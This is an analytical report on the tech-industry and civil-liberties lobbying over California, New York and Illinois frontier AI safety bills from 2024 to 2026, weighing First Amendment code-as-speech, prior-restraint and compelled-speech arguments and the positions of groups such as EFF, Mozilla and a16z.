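# Free-speech arguments and tech-industry lobbying against frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

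## The bills, the groups and the free-speech law involved

A frontier AI bill places safety, disclosure or liability duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four of these bills, and governors signed three. Many technology companies, investors and trade associations lobbied against the bills, as businesses facing new duties usually do. Some civil-liberties groups and open-source developers raised similar objections, even though opposing business regulation is not their purpose. People in both camps worried about open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People in both camps also invoked the US Constitution's First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech.

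One explanation is that the groups reached the same objection independently, from principles they already held. The best evidence for this is that a group made the same argument before 2024, preferably in a dispute where no AI company stood to gain, since the AI bills could not have prompted it. The explanation is also more plausible if the group applies its principle even when that is awkward for industry.

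The more suspicious explanation is that the groups raised similar objections because the same companies or donors funded them. A donation alone proves little, since donors look for groups that already agree with them. Much stronger evidence would be a group changing its position after receiving the money, or funded groups opposing a bill when similar unfunded groups did not.

The third explanation is tactical borrowing, where one side took up another's argument because it was useful. The evidence for this is in dates and wording, since a borrowed argument appears first in one camp's documents and later in the other's, often from an organisation that had shown no interest in it before. All three explanations could be true, either of different groups or of the same group on different bills.

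### What the bills require

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, withhold it if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable, hire an outside auditor every year |
| SB 53 (California) | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
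| RAISE Act (New York) | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 | Publish safety practices, report incidents, and undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the bills. Its final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train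 a covered model. Newsom vetoed the bill (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The bill places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no standard for what the framework must contain. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

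New York's law is similar. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it adds an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois then revived the requirement for independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes is absent from both the California and New York laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as otherwise modelled in large part on those two. SB 315 also requires large developers to give monthly updates to employees who raise concerns through an anonymous internal channel.

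SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have restricted what developers could release, while the laws from 2025 onward mostly require developers to publish and report information. The two approaches overlap, since SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, and SB 53 holds them to the plans they publish. Still, a free-speech objection that applies well to SB 1047 may apply poorly to the later laws, and vice versa.

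### Four kinds of organisation

Press accounts often put everyone who criticised these bills into one opposition. At least four kinds of organisation were involved:

- Civil-liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns and litigates on digital rights. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) defends free speech and began on university campuses. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) works across a wider field that includes privacy and discrimination.
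- Open-source organisations. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and releases its own.
- Free-market or tech-policy groups. TechFreedom and the R Street Institute are think tanks that tend to be sceptical of new regulation in general.
- Industry bodies. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress are trade associations for technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture-capital firm, and Y Combinator funds and coaches start-ups.

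These organisations can all say that a bill threatens open-source AI but want different outcomes. A civil-liberties group may object to one power the bill gives the state, which an amendment can remove. A developer of open models may want an exemption. A trade association speaks for its members, who may prefer no bill at all. Some organisations don't fit neatly into these categories. Hugging Face is a for-profit company with a commercial stake in open models, and a16z and Y Combinator are investors rather than trade associations.

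Treating these groups as one bloc hides differences in their formal positions on SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June 2024, lists every organisation that had registered a position. EFF appears under "Support If Amended", along with the local group Oakland Privacy. Chamber of Progress appears under opposition, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. The other ten organisations named above are not on the list, which means only that they had not registered a position with this committee by that date, and some of them spoke elsewhere.

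The same document gives a baseline for the borrowing explanation. It quotes the Chamber of Commerce on vague requirements, compliance costs and liability for other people's misuse of a model, and Chamber of Progress on the advantage the bill would give the largest incumbents. Neither group mentions speech in those passages. Committee staff chose the extracts, so the groups may have raised it elsewhere in their letters, but staff evidently did not consider speech the trade associations' main complaint in mid-2024.

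The industry, like the civil-liberties groups, was divided over these bills, so each position needs to be attributed to whoever held it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. A year later, Anthropic was a registered supporter of SB 53, which Chamber of Progress opposed.

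### Code as speech

Under the code-as-speech argument, writing or publishing software is expression protected by the First Amendment. The argument comes from a fight over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence to publish it. EFF assembled a legal team and sued the government on his behalf in February 1995. In April 1996 a federal trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that code is speech, finding no meaningful difference between a computer language and German or French.

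The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. They based their reasoning on source code, the text of a program as a human writes it, which another program must translate into machine-readable object code before a computer can run it. The majority said cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it makes a machine do something. The majority thought this argument went too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that could not give the government unlimited power to regulate talking.

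Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that an academic may use code to explain an idea, but thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt their messages, not to read it. On that view, exporting code is closer to shipping a tool than to publishing an article. The disagreement over whether to judge code by what it can express or by what people mostly use it for has not been fully resolved.

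*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow, writing "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and gave no opinion on object code. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, says this was because the government added a large exception to its rules and later backed away from them further in court, and the trial court dismissed the case as unripe, meaning there was no live dispute to decide. The appeals court's opinion is therefore not binding. EFF's statement that the case "resulted in establishing code as speech" fairly describes its influence but overstates its legal effect.

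The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit provided firmer authority in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the Sixth Circuit covers only Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and none of the four frontier AI bills comes from those states. The Third Circuit has since been more demanding, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printing guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges agreed that code can be protected speech but found that Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show its own code was expressive. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In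 August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign that it is expressive.

Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, and other cryptographers could read it. An AI model's weights are an enormous list of numbers that no one reads that way, which makes them more like the object code that *Bernstein* did not rule on. Defenders of open weights can answer that researchers exchange and study weights much as cryptographers exchanged source code. That may be right, but under the Third Circuit's approach they would have to support it with facts about how people use weights. Whether a model's output is speech is a separate question.

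The encryption cases bear on the three explanations. EFF was arguing that code is speech in 1995, and EFF (2026) still puts "Code is speech" first in a list of its achievements. ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* records that ACLU attorneys argued for Peter Junger, the law professor in that case. AI money cannot have produced either commitment. Businesses were on the same side then, too. In *Bernstein*, the ACLU and the National Association of Manufacturers signed the same friend-of-the-court brief, and a coalition of Silicon Valley software firms joined several law professors on another. Export controls hurt both free expression and software sales, which is enough to explain the alliance. Still, a group's long-held principle does not show that the group relied on it in a particular fight. EFF had argued that code is speech for three decades when it registered conditional support for SB 1047.

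### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government rule that stops expression before it happens, for example by requiring permission to publish. Suppose a city lets its mayor decide which newspapers may put vending racks on the pavement, with no standard beyond the public interest. The mayor could quietly refuse a hostile paper, and editors who need the permit might soften their coverage without being asked. The Supreme Court struck down a rule of this kind in 1988, and the *Bernstein* majority relied on that decision.

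American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A licensing scheme can survive only with tight procedural limits: a short, fixed time for the decision, prompt review by a court and, at least in some cases, a duty on the censor to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules did not meet the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. A very narrow exception for national security applies when publication would, in the words the *Bernstein* majority quoted, "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

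Whether SB 1047 amounted to a licence depends partly on the draft. The June 2024 version would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This somewhat resembles a licence, although the Assembly committee's staff insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The version that reached Newsom instead required a yearly independent audit. Developers would have judged the risk of their own models, and the Attorney General could have sued.

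A critic could still say that a ban on release, backed by penalties, stops publication as surely as a licence requirement does. A defender would compare the bill to a building code, which applies to a newspaper's printing plant without censoring the newspaper. The dispute matters because SB 1047's test was "unreasonable risk", which is far easier for a state to meet than the sure and immediate damage needed to justify a prior restraint. If a court had treated weights as speech and the ban as a prior restraint, California would have found the ban very hard to defend.

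### Compelled speech and levels of scrutiny

Compelled speech is speech that the law forces a person or company to make, such as a mandatory report or label. In the standard example, *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the right to speak includes the right not to speak, so New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate.

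Governments nevertheless compel a great deal of commercial speech. Food companies must print ingredients and listed companies must publish accounts, and courts generally allow this where the required statement is factual and uncontroversial. The disclosures required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act may not all meet that standard. A developer's account of the tests it ran looks like an ingredients list, but its account of how it defines and weighs catastrophic risk looks more like an opinion on a disputed subject. Ninth Circuit rulings on other California disclosure laws make that distinction important.

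Courts decide such cases by choosing a level of scrutiny, or how demanding a test to apply to a law that burdens speech. For example, a city ban on loudspeakers that criticise the mayor targets content and faces strict scrutiny. The city must show a compelling interest and a rule drawn as narrowly as possible, and it will almost certainly lose. A ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night applies regardless of content and faces intermediate scrutiny, so the city must show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. A requirement for safe wiring in all electrical equipment, including loudspeakers, hardly concerns speech and needs only a rational basis.

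The *Bernstein* majority found the licensing scheme invalid under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, so it did not choose between them. The *Junger* court chose intermediate scrutiny and said courts should consider what encryption code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. That reasoning considerably weakens the code-as-speech argument against safety laws. A court could accept that model weights are speech, apply *Junger*, and still uphold a rule aimed at what the model can do.

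## What civil-liberties and open-source groups said about SB 1047

EFF took an early position of "support if amended" on SB 1047 in a letter to Tom Umberg, chair of the California Senate's Judiciary Committee, on 26 March 2024. EFF (2024) said it could not support the bill as written and asked for one focused on CalCompute, a cloud computing cluster that the state would set up as a public alternative to the large companies' services. EFF suggested no new wording for the safety duties, so in effect it was offering to support a different and much smaller bill.

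### EFF's objections

Under the March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised it, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause what the final bill called a "critical harm". If the developer could exclude this, it made a "positive safety determination", certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from many of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down.

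EFF thought the bill left too many terms undefined. Its definition of a safety incident included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model, but the bill didn't define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". The list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity", and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and how. EFF was partly worried about competition, since only the richest companies could operate if few people could work out how to comply. The complaint about incidents seems stronger than the one about the list, because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and the mass-casualty weapons in this list set a high bar.

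EFF said risk assessment "is good practice and should be standard", but it objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, which it saw as punishing people for failing to predict the future. This somewhat overstates the danger. The criminal exposure came from the perjury clause, and perjury generally means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest developer whose forecast was wrong would have had a good defence. The bill also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF replied that problems may take longer to appear, which was a fair objection because the definition of hazardous capability included abilities that emerged only after outside experts had modified the model.

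EFF also doubted that developers could prevent misuse. It quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be ordinary because the malicious part is the web page or file, which isn't shown to the model. A model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. The example is persuasive about phishing but applies poorly to the harms in the bill. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the dangerous content is in the output, so the developer has something specific to test for and block.

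The privacy objection concerned companies that rent out large computing clusters. The bill required them to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and hand them to the state on request. Under the June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis, the records would have included payment card or cryptocurrency wallet numbers, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet address and time of each access. The clause on handing over records mentions no warrant or court order. But very few individuals could afford that much computing power, so most of the records would have been about companies and research institutions.

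Cluster operators also had to be able to shut down a customer's model. EFF complained that the bill was unclear about how the Attorney General, other law enforcement agencies or the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could demand a shutdown or the customer records. It feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully. The bill partly addressed this by letting the Attorney General ask a court to order a shutdown, or even the deletion of a model's weights, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The duty on cluster operators was vaguer, requiring them to be able to act "in the event of an emergency" without specifying who would declare one.

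EFF is the organisation most closely associated with the argument that code is speech, but its letter opposing the bill's safety duties makes no First Amendment claim. The letter does not contain the words "speech" or "expression", or mention open-source models. A free-speech lawyer could have turned EFF's shutdown objection into an argument about prior restraint. EFF may have thought a constitutional argument was weak, premature or unlikely to move legislators, but the letter does not show which.

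EFF was as suspicious of the industry as it was of the state. It urged the legislature to fund CalCompute in full so that the cluster would not depend, "through contracts or other secretive agreements", on the companies it was meant to compete with. It also asked for a permanent way for outsiders to comment on the bill's operation, to guard against industry capture. On CalCompute's funding, EFF was closer to the bill's supporters than to the trade associations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and supported the bill, sent the Senate committee much the same warning about private donations to the cluster.

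### Which civil-liberties groups took a position

The Assembly committee's June list of registered positions has a counterpart from the Senate in April. Lobbyists and members of the public can also state a position at a hearing. Together these records show the following:

| Group | Senate list, 2 April 2024 | Assembly list, 18 June 2024 | Assembly Judiciary hearing, 2 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
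| EFF | Not listed | Support if amended | No speaker on the bill |
| Oakland Privacy | Not listed | Support if amended | No speaker on the bill |
| ACLU | Not listed | Not listed | No speaker on the bill |
| FIRE | Not listed | Not listed | No speaker on the bill |

EFF is probably missing from the April list because of timing. Its letter is dated 26 March, the same day the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff last checked the web links in their analysis.

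In June, EFF's position was still "support if amended", though an observer at the Assembly hearing on 18 June could easily have missed this. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), EFF's representative, Danielle Kando-Kaiser, spoke after the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had called for opponents. Her turn came between lobbyists for a software trade association and the Consumer Technology Association. Bauer-Kahan said EFF "threw me off" after Kando-Kaiser stated its position and thanked Wiener's side for the conversation.

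EFF's unchanged position makes sense because, although legislators had removed the "sustained sequence" wording, the bill still contained the catch-all for comparable harms, the customer records and the certification under penalty of perjury. Nobody spoke for EFF on SB 1047 at the next Assembly hearing, on 2 July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), but organisations often rely on their letters, so this doesn't suggest that its position had changed. EFF's last position in these records is therefore conditional support, and anyone who counts it among the bill's opponents is relying on the substance of its letter rather than the position it registered. The opponents had reason to like that substance, and Context Fund, which spoke against the bill in July on behalf of open-source AI developers, hosts a copy of the letter on its website.

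The ACLU does not appear on either list. It was following the Assembly Judiciary Committee, because on the morning of the SB 1047 hearing its California lobbying arm opposed a bill on mental-health courts on privacy grounds. A committee member also discussed an ACLU letter about a different bill, on student conduct and protest at universities. This record does not show why the ACLU was absent from the SB 1047 lists. Advocacy groups choose a limited number of bills to work on, so its absence could reflect approval, indifference or a lack of staff time.

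FIRE is missing from the same lists and spoke at neither Assembly hearing. It had testified to Congress about AI and free speech in February 2024, but that testimony is not a position on SB 1047. These records support only the conclusion that FIRE took no part in the formal debate in the committees that considered the bill in April, June and July.

### The open-source letter

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face joined the formal debate later, with a letter to Wiener on 8 August 2024. They called themselves strong proponents of effective AI regulation and thanked Wiener's staff for listening. They also praised CalCompute, but this is weak evidence of a group's position on the bill, because the bill's sponsors liked CalCompute too, as did EFF and Chamber of Progress, a registered opponent.

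Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) complained that the bill put too much responsibility on whoever first trained a model. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its only guidance on the term was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The three organisations wanted a proper definition, written in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses. They also questioned whether a developer could honestly name tests sufficient to give this assurance, especially for modified copies of its model. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that trying to control users would damage rights such as privacy.

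The signatories also worried about the Frontier Model Division, which from 2027 would have had the power to change the computing threshold for a "covered" model. They expected start-ups and universities to pass the existing threshold before long as computing improved, and they wanted the law to require regular updates so that models that had proved harmless would no longer be covered.

This fear looks exaggerated for newly trained models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that, to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, a figure the Division could not change. Cheaper computing would have taken models out of the law's reach. The fear was more reasonable for companies that fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on new data. The June text treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25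 operations as the developer of a new one, and it set no minimum cost for them. As computing became cheaper, a start-up building on a large open model could have crossed that line with a fairly modest budget.

The signatories' remaining request was to broaden the bill's definition of open-source AI, which covered only models that anyone could freely modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and the signatories wanted the definition to include those models, perhaps with help from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In the June text, the term appears in the provisions for an advisory committee on open-source AI, which would have written testing guidelines and advised on possible tax credits. None of the main duties that Assembly staff summarised depended on the definition.

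Most of these requests were for amendments, but the letter ended by calling for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". Mozilla hardened its position after the legislature passed the bill, on 29 August according to Mozilla (2024). In a further statement, it acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but still expected the bill to concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it less safe. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks", which amounted to asking for a veto, though the statement did not use the word. EleutherAI and Hugging Face did not sign that statement, so the harder position is Mozilla's alone.

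### Long-held principles and company interests

Of these objections, privacy most clearly came from an existing principle. EFF sued AT&T in 2006 for helping the National Security Agency monitor its customers' communications, long before any AI developer could have benefited from the argument. Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, registered the same conditional support as EFF, though the committee did not print its reasons. Large companies would also have benefited if the privacy objection had succeeded, because the identity checks would have fallen on businesses like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate committee that those three companies controlled access to cloud computing. But the trade associations did not mention customer privacy in the parts of their letters that committee staff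 quoted.

Calling the bill vague is much weaker evidence that a group opposed it on principle. Civil-liberties groups have good reasons to dislike vague laws, which give officials discretion and make cautious people avoid lawful conduct. But nearly every business facing a new regulation calls it vague. The California Chamber of Commerce did so in June and, like EFF, also warned about criminal liability. EFF thought confusing rules would leave the market to the richest firms, while the Chamber said the bill made AI "too risky in California" in general. EFF's prediction is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would have been among the firms that benefited, although a company can dislike a rule even if it hurts its rivals more.

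Support for openness long predates SB 1047, but some of its defenders also had a commercial interest in it. Mozilla has published its browser's code for more than 25 years. The work on openness in AI that the August letter cites dates from early 2024, when SB 1047 was already before the legislature or about to be. But Mozilla had published a joint statement defending openness in AI in October 2023, so the bill did not create its position. Hugging Face has a commercial stake in openness, so its motives are less clear. At the July hearing, Wiener described Meta as the biggest open-source model developer he knew of, so a campaign for open models also protected one of the largest companies in the industry.

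Dates are a poor guide to who borrowed the openness argument from whom. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, says it raised concerns publicly in May 2024, and later described them as including "undue burdens" on open-source development. By June, the Chamber of Commerce was arguing that the bill would impede developers' ability to open-source their models. The three open-source organisations wrote in August, under a heading that also used the words "undue burdens", and Mozilla's introduction to their letter cited criticism from Y Combinator founders. The later date and shared wording are weak evidence that Mozilla copied the industry, because "undue burden" is a stock legal phrase and Mozilla had worked on open software for decades. The Chamber, a general business lobby, is more likely to have borrowed the argument, unless it was simply speaking for members that release open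 models.

The objection most useful to large companies was that developers should not be held responsible for what other people do with their models. EFF illustrated it with phishing emails, and the open-source groups used a ransom note. In July the Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around the engine. R Street's coalition letter of 27 August, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), treated the regulation of model development itself as the bill's fundamental flaw. The argument fits open-weight models fairly well but closed models badly. Once weights are public, the developer cannot control who runs them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. That company has far more control over misuse than the maker of a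 word processor or an engine. EFF's letter did not distinguish between open and closed models, so companies with closed models could also use its argument, though they needed it much less.

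## The industry campaign against SB 1047

The trade association Chamber of Progress wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March 2024, two weeks before EFF did. Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that SB 1047 regulated model developers when the problem was people who misuse models, and that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" before training a model. It also thought the bill would entrench the largest existing models, because companies that built on them would avoid duties that a newcomer training its own model would face. Todd O'Boyle, who signed the letter, did not mention free speech.

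Much of the industry ignored the bill until the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. One exception was Context Fund, whose founder, Chris Lengerich, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 April "from the investing perspective". In Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, Lengerich urged Wiener to replace the text with a law protecting independent researchers who test AI models. Lengerich also suggested requiring companies to publish benchmark results.

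### May to September 2024

The AI Alliance publicly opposed the bill in May. It later signed a statement supporting a veto, but only under its collective name, so it is hard to know which members agreed. Its founding members and collaborators include Hugging Face, IBM, Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. Hugging Face therefore belonged to an industry coalition against SB 1047 when it signed the more conciliatory letter with Mozilla and EleutherAI in August.

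The venture-capital firm a16z began its public campaign on 6 June with a podcast, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, in which Midha and Harris (2024) said that the bill had attracted little attention before the Senate vote. Two weeks later, Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, asked Californians to phone their Assembly members. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called for "zero liability at the model layer", which would have ruled out almost any version of the bill. He compared AI models to databases and other tools that help people "express themselves". The comparison came close to a free-speech argument, but he used it to argue that the technology was neutral, not that the Constitution protected it.

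Y Combinator published its founders' letter to the chairs of the two Assembly committees handling the bill on 21 June. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, reported that more than 140 founders of AI start-ups had signed it. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called it a "grassroots letter" that had come together in under 48 hours. "Grassroots" is a generous description because the signatories' investor issued the letter, although the founders may well have been worried.

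According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the founders had four main concerns: liability for misuse, thresholds that would soon look arbitrary, the shutdown requirement and vague wording. The letter also made the campaign's most disputed claim, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener denied this, and an honest mistake is not normally perjury.

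Large companies wrote separately. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage the release of open-source models like Meta's Llama. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* also describes long letters from Google and Microsoft. Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

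Free-market groups joined the campaign in the same month. Chilson, Stout, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The ten signatories included people from the Abundance Institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, ALEC Action, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute. They objected to the bill's compliance costs, its liability rules and its effect on open-source models.

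In late June a16z also launched a campaign website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for opponents of the bill. In an open letter released at about the same time, probably the same text, the firm warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business (quoted in Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024). Wiener answered both investment firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and a16z replied with a 14-page letter on 2 August.

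Two more letters followed on 6 August. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee about tax revenue, start-up jobs and the cost of compliance. It objected to a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, although other accounts of the bill from late July and early August quote a test of "reasonable assurance" instead. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for start-ups, supported CalCompute and acknowledged that the bill had improved, but it wanted national standards and thought start-ups would lose access to open models.

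Opponents then turned to Governor Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on 22 August, while the bill was still in the legislature. Five days later, R Street published a joint letter. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom, Engine, Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also signed it. The signatories described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum", but none was a civil-liberties group.

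The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) followed on 6 September with a request from fourteen business groups, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, NVCA and organisations with little obvious connection to frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association. NVCA (2024) sent its own request on 12 September.

The last large effort was *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which had 228 signatories. They included professors at Berkeley and Stanford, start-up founders, several people from a16z, O'Boyle, Lengerich and Yann LeCun. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Employees of Google, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, but their signatures are not evidence of their employers' positions.

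### a16z's legal case

The 2 August letter, signed by a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, was the campaign's most detailed legal document. It led with the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine limiting state laws that unduly burden trade between states (a16z, 2024). This suggests that the firm did not consider the First Amendment its strongest argument.

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike is usually valid unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. a16z called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil", because federal law already made bioweapons and large cyberattacks crimes. This understates the bill's potential benefits. Criminal law punishes attackers, while SB 1047 tried to stop models from helping them. The bill might not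 have worked, but preventing an attack has value even if the attack is already a crime.

The firm was right that a majority of Supreme Court justices had recently endorsed this kind of balancing, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), but it did not mention that California won. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The case is not an encouraging precedent for someone challenging a California law over its effect on national markets.

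a16z's next claim was that SB 1047 regulated conduct outside California. The bill did not say that a developer had to do business in the state, or deal with anyone there, before the duties applied. This was a real drafting problem, but probably not a fatal one. Courts presume that a state law stops at the state's borders, as a16z itself pointed out, so a judge could have read the missing limit into the bill. The firm also argued that developers could avoid the law by leaving California. If so, the law would have burdened other states much less than the Commerce Clause argument required.

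Later in the letter, a16z complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", and might therefore cover ordinary tools. That worry was misplaced because the main duties applied only above computing thresholds that no ordinary tool would reach. The firm's criticism of the poorly defined "reasonable assurance" standard was stronger, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also criticised the standard six days later.

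In a footnote, a16z cited *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material online. The Court worried that people unsure of what a vague law prohibited would censor themselves. a16z applied this reasoning to product development, arguing that uncertain developers would build less. It introduced the case with "Cf.", which lawyers use to signal that a source supports a point only by analogy. The firm did not claim that code, model weights or AI outputs are protected speech.

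a16z also compared the bill's shutdown requirement to "backdoors in encryption technology". A backdoor is a hidden means of access, usually proposed so that police can read encrypted messages, and security experts have long objected that criminals could find it too. The firm thought hackers could similarly exploit a "kill switch". The analogy is loose because a backdoor exposes private data, whereas someone who took over a shutdown mechanism could interrupt a service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The comparison would be closer if developers had to build a remote switch into every downloadable copy, but whether the bill required this was in dispute.

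Some of the letter's practical claims were weaker than its legal ones. The bill text it quoted set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a new model and 3 × 10^25 for *fine-tuning* a model that was already covered. To show how many models the bill would cover, a16z applied the lower figure to training and counted at least three models above it, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which had used less than half of 10^26 operations. The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training one model, so the firm's point that many start-ups had raised well over that amount to pay for training did not show that their models would be covered.

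### Chamber of Progress and prior restraint

The trade association Chamber of Progress made the free-speech argument that a16z left out. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated campaign page from mid-2024, the group called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech – in this case, code" and predicted that it would join a growing list of California laws facing First Amendment challenges.

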